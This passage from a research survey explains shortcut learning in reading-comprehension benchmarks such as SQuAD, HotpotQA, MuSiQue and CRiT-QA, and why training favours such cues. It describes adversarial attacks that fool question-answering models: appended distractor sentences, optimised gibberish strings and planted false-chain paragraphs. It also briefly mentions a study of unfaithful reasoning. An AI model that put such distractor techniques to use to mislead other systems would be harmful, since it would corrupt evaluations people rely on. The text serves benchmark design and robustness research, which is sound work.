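Rondeau and Hazen inferred a similar strategy from the errors of six systems and measured how well question words near the answer predict success. Given one question that all six systems answered exactly and one that they did not, choosing the one with more question words within ten words of its answer would identify the easy question about 60 percent of the time. Adding their measures of answer type and competing phrases raised this to 71 percent. The passage's school reading level gave 53 percent, where chance is 50 percent. Cues that help word matching therefore predict the systems' success better than what makes a text hard for people, though even the combined measures leave much unexplained.

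### Adding a sentence that shares the question's words

In ordinary SQuAD passages, the sentence that best matches the question usually contains the answer, so a high score can't show whether a model checks what the sentence means. Jia and Liang (2017), in *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, separated the two by adding a distractor to the end of the passage. They made it in four steps:

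1. Change the question so that it asks about something else, by replacing some words with antonyms and names or numbers with similar ones. "What ABC division handles domestic television distribution?" becomes "What NBC division handles foreign television distribution?"
2. Take a fake answer of the right type from a fixed list, in this case "Central Park".
3. Combine them into a statement: "The NBC division of Central Park handles foreign television distribution."
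4. Have crowdworkers correct the grammar and discard any sentence that conflicts with the real answer.

Jia and Liang tested sixteen models on 1,000 SQuAD questions. For each question, they tried up to five versions of the added sentence and kept the one that lowered the model's score most. Average F1 fell from 75.4 to 36.4. This selection exaggerates the damage, and it lowered people's scores too, from 92.6 to 79.5. In a fairer test with one randomly chosen sentence, the models averaged 46.6, a loss of 29 points, while people scored 89.2, a loss of 3.

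Jia and Liang conclude that the models can't distinguish a sentence that answers the question from one that merely shares words with it. In the four models they examined in detail, 96.6 percent of the new errors were answers taken from the added sentence, compared with 27.3 percent for people. As word matching would predict, the models also withstood the attack better on short questions, where changing a single word removes much of the overlap. Of the questions that the strongest BiDAF version still answered correctly, 32.7 percent had eight words or fewer, compared with 11.8 percent of those it now got wrong. It also did better when the original passage repeated a four-word phrase from the question, which word matching would also predict.

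The alternative explanation is that any strange text makes models perform worse. An encyclopedia article wouldn't mention an NBC division of Central Park, and *A Survey on Measuring and Mitigating Reasoning Shortcuts in Machine Reading Comprehension* classifies the attack as unnatural. Jia and Liang's own results partly support this explanation. They searched for the ten-word strings that lowered four models' scores the most. When the search could include the question's words, the resulting gibberish cut average F1 from 75.7 to 6.7. When it could use only common English words, F1 still dropped to 46.1, which matching the question's content words can't explain.

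However, the gibberish strings worked mainly against the model the search had targeted. When they were made for another model, F1 was between 45 and 61 in all but one case. The grammatical sentences transferred much better, lowering F1 to between 32 and 40 even when Jia and Liang had chosen them to fool a different model. This suggests that the grammatical sentences exploit a weakness the models share, while the gibberish relies on quirks of individual models.

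*Improving Machine Reading Comprehension via Adversarial Training* (2019) trained BERT to withstand small, deliberately harmful changes to its internal representation of the text. The model did better on ordinary questions but gained little extra resistance to the added sentences. This is further evidence that a general sensitivity to disturbance does not explain the errors those sentences cause.

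But the models did more than count shared words. In another example, the question asks for the quarterback who was 38 in Super Bowl XXXIII, and the correct answer is John Elway. The added sentence says Jeff Dean had jersey number 37 in "Champ Bowl XXXIV". It shares only "quarterback" and "bowl" with the question, while the original sentence about Elway shares "Super", "Bowl", "XXXIII" and "38". BiDAF still switched to Jeff Dean. Sugawara and colleagues found that even on the attacked questions, the sentence most similar to the question contained the correct answer 65.7 percent of the time. On those questions, BiDAF scored 58.2 F1 with the whole passage and 81.1 with that sentence alone.

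A looser form of word matching could explain this. Jia and Liang replaced names and numbers with ones that had similar word vectors, which are lists of numbers that represent how a word is used. Neural readers process words as such vectors, so they may treat "XXXIV" as a near match for "XXXIII".

Attacks that change only the question avoid the problem of adding a strange sentence to the passage. According to *A Survey on Measuring and Mitigating Reasoning Shortcuts in Machine Reading Comprehension*, models did worse when Rychalska and co-authors replaced important question words with synonyms, and when Gan and Ng reworded questions using words near a wrong answer in the passage. Gan and Ng's result is stronger evidence of word matching than the results from added sentences, because the passage is unchanged and the misleading cue is the words the question shares with the text near the wrong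 answer.

Jia and Liang also tried to remove the weakness by training BiDAF on passages with added sentences. Its F1 under attack rose from 34.8 to 70.4. When they then put the added sentence at the start of the passage and used different fake answers, the retrained model scored only 39.2. It had apparently learned to ignore the last sentence and reject the usual fake answers. The original model did about equally badly under both versions of the attack, so its errors were not caused by the sentence's position at the end or by the particular fake answers.

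### Position, word order and sentence order

As the retrained BiDAF shows, a model can also use a sentence's position as a cue. SQuAD contains such a cue even without an attack. *Look at the First Sentence* (2020) counted 28,263 of 87,599 training questions with answers in the first sentence, or 32 percent, where an even spread over about five sentences would give about 19. Training models on those questions alone sharply lowered their scores on SQuAD's development set, where two thirds of the answers are in later sentences. Shuffling the sentences in the training passages restored most of the performance, so the questions were good enough to learn from and the fixed answer position had caused most of the drop.

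Those models had trained on an extreme selection. *Assessing the Benchmarking Capacity of Machine Reading Comprehension Datasets* (2019) altered the development sets of ten benchmarks to see which features of the text a model's score depended on. Shuffling the sentences lowered scores by less than 10 percent on every benchmark except HotpotQA, whose questions draw on several paragraphs. A model that depended heavily on the answer's position, or on how one sentence follows from another, should have lost more.

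Other changes removed particular kinds of words or scrambled them. On the original SQuAD, the model scored about 91.5 with intact passages.

| Change to the SQuAD text | Score |
|---|---|
| Pronouns removed | 91.2 |
| Causal words removed | 91.2 |
| Logical words removed | 91.0 |
| Only content words kept | 80.7 |
| All words in the passage shuffled | 35.9 |
| Only function words kept | 17.4 |

Removing function words such as "the" and "of", which the word-matching procedure discards in its first step, lowered the model's score only slightly. Keeping all the words but putting them in random order lowered it by 61 percent. Shuffling would not affect a program that only checked which words a passage contained, but word matching also needs the answer to be near the question's words. Shuffling the whole passage destroys that nearness along with the grammar, so the drop could reflect either word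 matching or real use of sentence structure.

The results for logical and causal words mainly reflect what the benchmark's questions require. If a model can answer the questions without words like "not" or "because", the benchmark rarely tests those words, but the model may still use them when present.

### QuALITY, a benchmark designed to defeat skimming

Most of these tests look for overlap in benchmarks that already exist. Pang, Parrish and colleagues (2021) tried to prevent shortcuts in *QuALITY* while its questions were being written. The benchmark has 6,737 multiple-choice questions about stories and articles that average about 5,000 words and punctuation marks. They hired 22 writers, most with degrees or professional experience in literature or teaching. The writers had to read each text in full and write questions that drew on several parts of it.

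Five other people then tried each question. They read the question and its four options, had 40 seconds to skim the text or search it for keywords, and had 5 more seconds to choose. Others answered without a time limit, to confirm that the question had one clear answer. If most of the timed readers got a question wrong, Pang and colleagues classed it as hard and paid its writer a bonus. Half of the final questions are classed as hard. The writers could therefore earn more by avoiding questions that a quick search would solve, whereas SQuAD's crowdworkers could write a question by rewording a sentence from the passage.

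Pang and colleagues tested for word overlap by always choosing the option with the largest share of its words in the text. This was right 26.6 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent for guessing. The test rules out one cue, since the correct options don't repeat the text more than the wrong ones do. But it doesn't compare the text with the question, so it doesn't show whether the question's words point to the relevant passage.

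Another experiment by Pang and colleagues suggests that sentences sharing words with the question help models answer it, to some extent. Most models of the time couldn't take in a whole article, so the researchers gave them about 300 words, made up of the sentences that shared the most words with the question. Their best model got 53.8 percent right with this extract, nearly as much as the 55.4 percent it got when a trained search model chose the sentences. Without any of the article, it got 43.3 percent, about 10 points less than with the word-overlap extract. That is still well above chance, so the questions and options must also contain cues that don't depend on the article. People who read the whole article got 93.5 percent.

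## Shortcuts in questions meant to need several paragraphs

Like QuALITY, some other benchmarks ask questions meant to make a reader combine facts from two or more parts of a text. The most studied of these multi-hop benchmarks is HotpotQA (2018), which has about 113,000 questions on Wikipedia articles.

Each HotpotQA question comes with ten paragraphs. Crowdworkers wrote the question from two of them, the gold paragraphs. The other eight are distractors, which an automatic search picked because their wording resembles the question. Most of the questions are bridge questions, where one gold paragraph identifies a person or thing (the bridge entity) and the other gives the requested fact about it. About a fifth are comparison questions, such as "Who was born first, Arthur Conan Doyle or Penelope Lively?"

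### How one paragraph can be enough

Min, Wallace and colleagues (2019), in *Compositional Questions Do Not Necessitate Multi-hop Reasoning*, describe a bridge question that asks for the former name of the animal that a Congolese nature reserve protects. One gold paragraph identifies the reserve's animal as the bonobo, and the other gives its former name, the pygmy chimpanzee. But only one of the ten paragraphs is about an animal, so a model can find the answer there without using the paragraph about the reserve. This is answer-type matching with a narrower type than "person" or "date". The crowdworkers couldn't have prevented this shortcut, because they never saw the distractors.

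*CRiT-QA* (Yun, Kwon and Kim, 2026) gives an example in which a large language model was asked, "In which county is Mark Dismore's birthplace located?" A paragraph describes the city of Greenfield as the seat of Hancock County, Indiana. The model correctly answered "Hancock County", but when asked where Dismore was born, it replied "Unanswerable". Without his birthplace, the paragraph gives no reason to connect him with Hancock County, and Yun and colleagues conclude that the model matched the word "county" in the question to the county in the text. A single example can't rule out that the model instead recalled the answer from its training.

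### Models that can't combine paragraphs

To find out how many HotpotQA questions have such a shortcut, Min and colleagues built a version of BERT that reads the question with one paragraph at a time. For each paragraph, it proposes an answer and estimates the probability that the paragraph contains no answer. The final answer comes from the paragraph where that probability is lowest. The model can't combine facts from different paragraphs, yet it scored 67.1 F1. The best system on the public leaderboard in March 2019 scored 69.8, although on a different, hidden set of questions.

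People can also answer many of these questions with only one gold paragraph. On 200 bridge questions, graduate students who saw all ten paragraphs scored 87.4 F1, while another group who did not see the gold paragraph that lacked the answer scored 82.1. This is good evidence that the questions allow shortcuts, but it doesn't show that a model with access to all ten paragraphs takes those shortcuts.

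Min and colleagues then read 100 bridge questions to see what made a single paragraph sufficient.

| What the question requires, given its ten paragraphs | Share |
|---|---|
| Facts from both gold paragraphs | 27% |
| One paragraph, mostly because only one candidate is of the right type | 35% |
| One paragraph, because part of the question already identifies the answer | 26% |
| One paragraph, because the question asks for a single fact | 8% |
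| Unclear, because the reference answer is wrong or ambiguous | 4% |

Better distractors could repair only the 35 percent of questions in the second row. One question they could not repair asks which industrialist, known as the father of modern American shipbuilding, founded Kaiser Ventures. The company has a single founder, so the description of him is unnecessary no matter what the other paragraphs contain.

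Min and colleagues measured the role of answer types by cutting each question to five words, starting from the question word. The model's F1 fell only from 67.1 to 52.1. Five words can specify a narrow type, such as "what government position", so this shortcut is stronger here than the bare question word was in SQuAD. Shortcuts worked much less well on comparison questions. The model scored 54.5 F1 on those that clearly need two facts, which Min and colleagues describe as near chance.

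Chen and Durrett (2019), in *Understanding Dataset Design Choices for Multi-hop Reasoning*, restricted their model further by making it score every sentence separately and pick one that contained the answer. It succeeded on 57.2 percent of HotpotQA questions, compared with 5.4 percent for a random choice. The figures for SQuAD were 88.0 and 22.1 percent. One HotpotQA question asks for the head office of the hotel company to which the Oberoi family belongs. A reader is meant to find out first that the company is the Oberoi Group, but the sentence that places its head office in Delhi already shares "Oberoi", "hotel company" and "head office" with the question.

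The 57.2 percent is only a rough estimate of the share of questions a model could solve without combining sentences, because a sentence can contain several plausible answers. Chen and Durrett acknowledge that the estimate may be too high.

Answer options provide another shortcut. On WikiHop, the part of QAngaroo built from Wikipedia, a model given the question and options but no passage got 59.7 percent right. The best of three published systems got 64.8 percent with the passage. Chen and Durrett also made a multiple-choice version of HotpotQA by adding nine random names from the paragraphs to each correct answer. Without the passages, a model got 68.0 percent right, and a version of BiDAF that read them got 70.0 percent. When they trained that network to select spans and gave it the options only at test time, it got 76.0 percent. The passages were therefore useful, but the network learned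 to make little use of them when it was trained with the options.

Word overlap alone is a weaker cue in HotpotQA, though it can still point to the answer. Schlegel and colleagues give a question about the 2010 population of a city near Marietta Air Force Station. Only one sentence in the passages contains "2010", and it states the population. Across 50 HotpotQA questions, however, their simple classifier, based mostly on word overlap, identified the needed sentences with an F1 of only 0.26, the same as on NewsQA. It found 60 percent of the needed sentences, but four out of five sentences it picked were unnecessary. The researchers were surprised that it did even this well, because HotpotQA's distractors also share many words with the question.

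### Adding paragraphs with a competing answer

If a model relies on having only one candidate, adding a second should mislead it. Min and colleagues collected 50 Wikipedia paragraphs similar to each question and selected the eight that their one-paragraph model rated most likely to contain the answer. With these as distractors, the model's F1 fell from 67.1 to 46.8. When they also required the distractors to be about the same type of entity as the gold paragraphs, F1 fell to 40.7.

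They then retrained the model on distractors chosen in the same way, and its F1 rose to 60.1, or 58.4 with the restriction on type. Because the retrained model still read one paragraph at a time, it must have found other cues within single paragraphs. Recovery after retraining therefore doesn't prove that a model has learned to combine facts.

Jiang and Bansal (2019), in *Avoiding Reasoning Shortcuts*, wrote distractors for specific shortcuts. In their example, the question asks what title the father of goalkeeper Kasper Schmeichel won in a 1992 vote by IFFHS, a football statistics organisation. The intended route is to identify the father as Peter Schmeichel and then find his title, "World's Best Goalkeeper". The shortcut is to search for "voted", "IFFHS" and "1992". Jiang and Bansal blocked it in four steps:

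1. Copy the gold paragraph that contains the answer.
2. Replace the answer with a similar one, such as "World's Best Defender".
3. Replace the name of the bridge entity, in this case Peter Schmeichel, with the title of an unrelated article. The copy is now about something else, so the correct answer to the question stays the same.
4. Put the copy in the place of an ordinary distractor.

They made four such copies for each gold paragraph containing the answer. They also added a real paragraph with the same title as each copy, so that a model couldn't recognise the copies by their out-of-place titles. In a check of 50 altered examples, none of the copies contradicted the correct answer.

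The table gives exact-match scores for a standard network and one designed to work in two steps. Jiang and Bansal trained some versions to mark the evidence sentences as well as answer the question.

| Model | Ordinary training, ordinary test | Ordinary training, altered test | Training with altered passages, altered test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 42.3 | 26.7 | 37.7 |
| Standard, marking evidence | 43.1 | 34.0 | 44.7 |
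| Two-step | 47.7 | 34.7 | 40.7 |
| Two-step, marking evidence | 46.4 | 32.3 | 46.9 |

The standard network lost 15.7 points. Jiang and Bansal left the comparison questions, 21 percent of the test, unchanged, so the loss on the remaining questions was about 20 points. In 96.3 percent of the cases where the network switched from a right answer to a wrong one, its new answer included text from an added paragraph. This is direct evidence that the network used the shortcut, because the text supporting the correct answer was still there and only the cue had become ambiguous.

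The network may have had another way to answer, because its score fell less when it also had to mark the evidence in the same passages. Training with altered passages helped too, but that gain is hard to interpret. The altered copies swap in random titles and answers, and the network may have learned to recognise them despite the matching titles.

### How MuSiQue blocks shortcuts

In both experiments, the researchers tried to repair questions that crowdworkers had already written. Trivedi, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2021), in *MuSiQue*, instead built multi-hop questions out of single-hop ones and discarded combinations that allowed a shortcut. For example, "Who succeeded the first President of Namibia?" combines two questions:

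- Who was the first President of Namibia? (Sam Nujoma)
- Who succeeded Sam Nujoma? (Hifikepunye Pohamba)

The combination is useful only if a reader needs the name from the first question to answer the second. Trivedi and colleagues therefore removed the name and checked whether a model could still find the answer. Writing *M* for the model, *C* for the paragraphs, and *q*₁, *a*₁, *q*₂ and *a*₂ for the two questions and their answers, they required

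*M*(*q*₂ without *a*₁, *C*) ≠ *a*₂ and *M*(*q*₁, no paragraphs) ≠ *a*₁

The second requirement removes first steps that the model could answer without reading.

The MuSiQue paper uses a simple calculation to show when a shortcut helps a model. If a model completes each of *k* steps with probability *p*, independently of the others, it completes them all with probability *p*^*k*. If it can guess the last answer without the earlier ones with probability *r*, the shortcut's success rate is *r* however long the chain is. With *p* = 0.9, following a four-step chain succeeds 66 percent of the time, so a shortcut with *r* = 0.7 would do better. The MuSiQue dataset is meant to keep *r* below *p*^*k*.

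Trivedi and colleagues took single-hop questions from five existing datasets, including SQuAD, to use as steps in longer questions. Only 26.5 percent of the second-step questions passed their test for shortcuts, compared with 74.5 percent of the first-step questions. Crowdworkers then turned chains of the questions that passed into 24,814 questions with two to four steps. Each comes with 20 paragraphs, and the distractors are from the same pool as the gold paragraphs, so a model can't recognise the gold ones by their style or source. The training questions share no steps, answers or gold paragraphs with the test questions.

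A model that used only one paragraph scored 32.0 F1 on MuSiQue and 64.8 on HotpotQA, with about the same number of training examples for each. Trivedi and colleagues also undid individual design choices to see how much each one mattered.

| Version of MuSiQue | One paragraph | Paragraphs without the question | All paragraphs and the question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final version | 32.0 | 3.4 | 42.3 |
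| Distractors from all of Wikipedia | 41.7 | 12.4 | 50.3 |
| No test for shortcuts between steps | 59.2 | 8.6 | 60.6 |
| Random split into training and test questions | 85.1 | 69.5 | 87.3 |

The way questions were split between training and test sets had the largest effect. With a random split, a model scored 69.5 F1 without the question, presumably because many of the same steps and answers appeared in its training data. This shortcut does not depend on the number of steps, and stronger distractors would not remove it.

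MuSiQue greatly reduces one-paragraph shortcuts but doesn't eliminate them. When Trivedi and colleagues trained new models on the finished benchmark and repeated their filtering test, 21 percent of the second-step questions failed it. The one-paragraph model's lower score on MuSiQue also reflects harder questions. The model reached 64 percent of the 49.8 F1 scored by the best system in the paper. On 2WikiMultiHopQA, another multi-hop benchmark, it reached 75 percent, scoring 60.1 to the best system's 79.8. MuSiQue's advantage is therefore much smaller in relative terms than in raw scores. People scored 78.0 on MuSiQue, so its questions were answerable.

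A low one-paragraph score can therefore be misleading without a full model's score for comparison. *Constructing A Multi-hop QA Dataset for Comprehensive Evaluation of Reasoning Steps* (2020), which introduced 2WikiMultiHopQA, reports that a single-hop BERT scored 55.9 F1 on the dataset, 8.7 points less than on HotpotQA, and concludes that many of the dataset's questions require several steps. But the paper's multi-hop baseline, an older type of network, scored only 41.0 on the same dataset.

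A stricter version of MuSiQue pairs every question with a copy whose paragraphs lack the answer to one step. A model gets credit only if it identifies which copy is answerable. The one-paragraph model dropped from 35.7 to 2.3 on the test set, while the best full model dropped from 52.3 to 34.8. This version separates the two models much better because a model that skips a step can't detect when the evidence for that step is missing. MuSiQue is still in use, and *Compositional Self-Improvement* (2026) tests language models on its 2,417 answerable development questions.

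### CRiT-QA: invented facts and false chains

Yun and colleagues turned MuSiQue into a harder test for large language models. They kept the questions but used a language model to replace the real answer at every step with an invented one and rewrite the gold paragraphs to match, so that a model can't recall the answer from training. They also added one false chain for each step of the question. Each false chain follows the correct one up to a certain step, then branches off, using names of the same type as the real ones.

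In an invented version of the Dismore question, the correct chain is that Dismore was born in Velden and Velden is in Corrin County. One false chain branches off at the first step, with the statements that he went to school in Ostry and that Ostry buys its water from Pell County. The other branches off at the second step, with the statement that Velden shares a fire service with Tarn County. The passage now mentions three counties, so a model can no longer find the answer by picking the only county. A question with *n* steps gets up to *n*(*n* + 1)/2 false statements, or three for two steps and ten for four.

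Yun and colleagues tested two models at each stage of this process. The table gives exact match, with F1 in brackets.

| Text given with the question | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Original gold paragraphs | 59.08 (73.99) | 34.96 (47.36) |
| Gold paragraphs with invented facts | 50.86 (62.02) | 24.77 (31.18) |
| Invented facts and false chains | 47.74 (57.33) | 19.30 (25.20) |
| No text | 0.00 (1.74) | 0.00 (1.27) |

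Gemini 2.5 Pro's exact match fell by 11.3 points in all, and the invented facts accounted for 8.2 of them. The passage contained no distractors at that stage, so a model could still answer by picking the only county. Blocking that shortcut therefore can't explain most of the fall. Yun and colleagues attribute the 8.2-point drop to the difficulty of setting aside memorised facts, though mistakes in the rewritten paragraphs could also have contributed.

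The paper gives Gemini 2.5 Pro's score on the complete test as 47.74 in this comparison but 44.27 in its main results. The lower figure fits the rest of the paper better, because it matches the average of the model's scores on two-, three- and four-step questions, weighted by how many of each are in MuSiQue's development set. If it is correct, the false chains lower the score by 6.6 points instead of 3.1, which is still less than the invented facts do.

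Even the loss from the false chains is an uncertain measure of shortcut use. It could overstate shortcut use, because extra text may distract a model that follows the correct chain. It could also understate it, because Yun and colleagues changed the relations in the false chains as well as the names. In the invented example, only Corrin County is in a statement about a place's location. A model could match that relation to the question and answer correctly without knowing where Dismore was born. Jiang and Bansal's copies block this shortcut because they keep the relation and change only the names.

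All ten models did worse on CRiT-QA than on the original questions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 fell from 54.86 to 40.25 exact match and GPT-4o from 47.66 to 39.59. All ten also did worst on four-step questions, but these have both longer chains and more false statements, so it is unclear how much each contributes. Yun and colleagues don't report a human score, so it is hard to tell how many errors come from flawed items. The newest models they tested, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5, date from 2025, so the results are little evidence of how the strongest models of late 2026 would do.

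Guo, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *How Do LLMs Perform Two-Hop Reasoning in Context?*, tested false chains in a simpler setting. In a prompt where A is the father of B and B is the father of C, the model has to name A's grandchild. Three base models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, trained to predict text but not to follow instructions, could do this. But when the prompt also described a second, unrelated family, they named one of the two grandchildren at random. The relations in both families were the same, so the models could find the right answer only by following the names. They learned to follow the correct chain after very little training on such problems.

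## Why training leads models to shortcuts

Training adjusts a model step by step to lower its loss, a measure of how poorly it predicts the answers to the training questions. The loss depends only on the answers, not on how the model reached them. If a cue and the intended skill give the same answer to most training questions, a model can lower its loss almost as far with the cue as with the skill. It then tends to rely on whichever it learns faster.

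### A numerical example

Suppose there are 100 training questions, each with 100 candidate phrases. On 90 of them, the cue and the skill both lead to the right answer. On the other 10, the cue narrows the choice to two phrases, and the model needs the skill to choose between them. The usual loss for one question is −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gives to the correct answer. Assume *p* is 0.99 whenever the model's method identifies the answer.

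| What the model has learned | *p* on the 90 questions | *p* on the 10 questions | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.01 | 0.01 | 4.61 |
| The cue | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.08 |
| The skill | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.01 |

The cue alone achieves more than 98 percent of the reduction in loss that the skill would bring.

The 10 harder questions still train the model somewhat on the skill. With this loss, each question changes the model's scores for the candidate phrases in proportion to 1 − *p*. Once the model has learned the cue, the 10 harder questions contribute 10 × 0.5 = 5. If the training set had 90 harder questions and 10 easy ones, the harder questions would contribute 90 × 0.5 = 45.

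### Matched questions with and without a shortcut

Existing benchmarks don't label which questions have shortcuts, so Lai and colleagues built two datasets from SQuAD in which every item has a shortcut version and a harder version. The harder version requires a reader to recognise a paraphrase. In the first dataset, QWM-Para, the shortcut is answer-type matching, which they call "question word matching". They made it in four steps:

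1. Take SQuAD questions that begin with "who", "when" or "where", and drop those whose answer sentence contains a second phrase of the matching type.
2. Reword the question by machine-translating it into German, then Chinese, then back into English. Drop the item if more than 25 percent of the question's content words still occur in the answer sentence.
3. For the harder version, pair the reworded question with the full passage.
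4. For the shortcut version, delete every other sentence that contains a phrase of the matching type.

One question is "When did Luther graduate?" In the harder version, Luther enters the University of Erfurt in 1501 and receives his master's degree in 1506, so a reader has to connect "graduate" with receiving a degree. In the shortcut version, 1506 is the only date, so a reader can pick it without making that connection.

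The second dataset, SpM-Para, uses word matching, or "simple matching". Lai and colleagues selected questions that shared at least 75 percent of their content words with the answer sentence, then reworded that sentence by the same translation method. The harder version has only the reworded sentence, while the shortcut version has both the original and the reworded one. They shuffled the sentences in both versions so that the order would provide no clues. QWM-Para has 7,072 pairs and SpM-Para has 8,514.

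To check the quality of the questions, they read 80 of them, 20 pairs from each training set. Of the 40 harder questions, bad paraphrasing had made 4 unanswerable and another 6 didn't require the paraphrase, which leaves 30 that worked as intended. Of the 40 shortcut questions, 36 could be answered with the shortcut. One of the paper's own examples is also flawed, because the translation turned "defections" into "errors" and the harder passage no longer mentions the defections that the question is about.

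Lai and colleagues then trained BiDAF and BERT on mixtures with between 0 and 90 percent shortcut questions, averaging five runs for each. As the share of shortcut questions rose, BiDAF's F1 fell from 69 to 55 on the harder QWM-Para questions but changed little on the shortcut questions. BERT scored higher overall but declined in the same way, and the results on SpM-Para were similar. BiDAF answered the Luther question correctly after training only on harder questions. When more than 70 percent of the training questions had shortcuts, it still looked for a date but no longer connected "graduate" with the degree.

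Lai and colleagues conclude that shortcut questions hinder a model from learning to recognise paraphrases. But part of the 14-point fall may come from having fewer paraphrase examples to learn from, because each shortcut question replaced its harder version in training. When 90 percent of the 6,306 training questions were shortcuts, only about 630 were harder ones. Training a model on those 630 questions alone would show how much of the fall this explains.

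Even when trained only on harder questions, both models did much better on shortcut questions. Lai and colleagues suspected that the models were guessing among phrases of the right type, which always works when the passage contains only one. To test this, they made a variant of QWM-Para, replacing the names, dates and places in the harder passages with others of a random type, so that the answer to a "who" question might be "America". Models trained only on these altered questions did about equally well on the shortcut and harder versions, as expected if guessing had caused the gap. The gap returned as the share of shortcut questions in training rose. The altered passages make little sense, but the results support the finding that the mix of training questions matters.

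### How quickly models learn the cue and the skill

Lai and colleagues compared how hard the two versions are to learn by training BERT separately on 1,000 questions from each and measuring how well it fitted those same questions. On QWM-Para, BERT reached 90 F1 after 250 training steps with the shortcut version and 350 with the harder one. The researchers also limited how many hidden units (the numbers a layer passes on) in BERT's last layer could influence the answer. With the shortcut version, 96 units were enough for 91 F1, while the harder version needed 384. The pattern was the same on SpM-Para.

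The second test left BERT's earlier layers intact, so it measures how much information the final choice requires, not how large a model must be. The versions also differ in ways other than the cue. QWM-Para's shortcut passages are shorter, and SpM-Para's contain the answer twice, which may explain some of the difference in learning speed.

Another experiment tracked which questions a model learned first when it trained on both versions together. When 90 percent of the training questions from QWM-Para were shortcut questions, BiDAF's score on shortcut questions rose quickly in the first 300 steps and then stayed around 85 F1. Its score on the harder questions barely changed over the next 800 steps. When only 10 percent were shortcut questions, the gap between the two scores peaked at 27 points and then narrowed to 24, as F1 on the harder questions rose above 60.

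This order fits the numerical example. The model learns the cue first in both cases, and what happens next depends on how many questions the cue leaves unsolved. However, the gap narrows by only 3 points, perhaps because guessing by type still helped more on the shortcut questions.

Small training batches may also encourage shortcuts. Lai and colleagues trained BERT on six questions at each step. If one question in ten is too hard to answer from the cue alone, about 53 percent of batches (0.9⁶) contain no such question, and those steps don't favor the skill over the cue.

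### Which shortcut a model learns when several work

Shinoda and colleagues found that BERT and RoBERTa preferred the position shortcut to word matching and answer type. This preference appeared early in training. The models' scores on questions where only the position shortcut worked rose sharply within the first several hundred steps.

To measure how easy each cue is to learn, they made training sets in which only one of the three cues worked and calculated a description length for each set. They trained a model on a small portion of the set, had it predict the answers in the next portion, added that portion to the training data, and repeated this until they had used the whole set. The description length is the sum of −log₂ *p* over all the predictions, so it is small if the model needs few examples to start predicting well. The table gives it in thousands of bits. The SQuAD and Natural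 Questions figures aren't comparable because the sets differ in size.

| Cue that works | SQuAD, BERT | SQuAD, RoBERTa | Natural Questions, BERT | Natural Questions, RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position | 4.65 | 4.22 | 6.28 | 5.37 |
| Word matching | 4.94 | 3.73 | 12.24 | 9.08 |
| Answer type | 5.75 | 4.52 | 11.76 | 8.83 |

Position is the easiest cue to learn in three of the four columns. In the fourth, RoBERTa on SQuAD, the model learned word matching more easily than position but still relied more on position when all three cues worked. Ease of learning therefore doesn't fully predict which cue a model will use.

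On multiple-choice questions, the cue a model relies on most can change during training. Shinoda and colleagues compared two cues: choosing the option that shares the most words with the passage and question, and choosing an option that contains a particular word. In RACE, the word most strongly associated with correct options was "and". The models relied more on shared words early in training, but more on the particular word by the end. Shinoda and colleagues suggest that models like BERT can compare words from the start but need hundreds of steps to learn that one word tends to mark correct options.

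A model's pretraining also affects how much it relies on shortcuts. BERT and RoBERTa have the same design, but RoBERTa did better on questions where none of the three cues worked. Shinoda and colleagues attribute this to RoBERTa's different pretraining.

### What recent experiments on synthetic tasks add

Two papers from 2026 examine the same competition in small models trained on artificial data. This setup allows much tighter control than SQuAD does, but the results may not carry over to ordinary text.

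Liao and Liang (2026), in *Shortcut Before Circuit*, studied what happens when two rules always give the same answer in training. Their documents are lists of statements that assign values to items, followed by a question about an item's current value. The correct rule is to take the latest value. But each outdated value appeared several times and the current one only once, so taking the rarest value also worked. They trained 75 models, using three random seeds for each of 25 combinations of data settings, and all were at least 99.9 percent accurate.

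To find out which rule a model followed, Liao and Liang edited test documents so that the latest value became the common one and the outdated value the rare one. In one combination of settings, the edit moved the model towards the rare value in 10 percent of documents with one seed, 48 percent with another and 98 percent with the third. In 13 of the 25 combinations, the results for the three seeds differed by more than 30 percentage points. Both rules gave the same loss, so the data did not determine which one a model learned, and the outcome depended in large part on chance.

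The data did determine how long the models relied on a different shortcut, copying the value at a fixed distance from the end of the document. When the answer could be at any of three distances, this shortcut was right a third of the time, and the models' accuracy stayed almost exactly there until they stopped using it. They took between 4,220 and 6,100 steps on average to stop using it when outdated values appeared three times, but only about 400 when they appeared 16 times. The shortcut failed on most training documents, so training strongly favored replacing it, and all 75 models did.

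In *How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training?*, Wang, Alazali and Zhong (2026) trained models on arithmetic in which numbers wrap around at 97. Each example contained a problem such as 2 × 9 − 19, an intermediate step (18 − 19) and a result. A model can calculate the result from the intermediate step, which takes one operation, or from the original problem, which takes two. Wang and colleagues varied how reliable each source was by inserting random errors into both the problems and the intermediate steps of the training data.

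Below a certain error rate in the intermediate steps, the models calculated the result from the intermediate step, which took one operation, even when calculating it from the problem would have given a slightly lower loss. Once errors passed that rate, the models largely ignored the intermediate step and calculated the result from the problem. Wang and colleagues attribute the preference for the one-operation rule to simplicity bias, a tendency of training to find simpler rules first. The simpler rule was also the intended one in this task, so simplicity bias produces shortcuts in reading comprehension only because benchmark questions often allow a rule that is simpler than reading.

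### Changing the mix of training questions

If models learn shortcuts because most training questions allow them, one remedy is to add questions where the shortcut fails. Shinoda and colleagues measured how many are needed by training BERT on sets of 5,000 SQuAD questions and varying the share of such questions. One shortcut they tested was looking for the answer in the first sentence. BERT did equally well on questions where this works and questions where it fails when 70 percent of the training questions had their answer outside the first sentence. In SQuAD as a whole, the share is already 68 percent.

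On RACE, with training sets of 4,000 questions, models scored the same whether or not the shortcut worked when 80 percent of the training questions defeated the particular-word cue, or 90 percent for the shared-words cue. At higher percentages, they did worse on questions where the shortcut worked. Another drawback of this remedy is the effort of finding or writing so many questions that defeat the cue.

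For word matching and answer type, BERT did better on the shortcut questions at almost every mix of training questions. Shinoda and colleagues conclude that changing the mix alone can't stop a model from learning these two cues. But equal scores may be the wrong target, because a model that understands the text could still do better on shortcut questions. If a question asks for a date and the passage contains only one, any reader has fewer chances to go wrong. Position is a fairer test, because having the answer in the first sentence doesn't make a question easier to understand.

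The new questions also have to vary, or the model may replace one cue with another, as BiDAF apparently did after training on Jia and Liang's added sentences.

### Collecting questions that a model gets wrong

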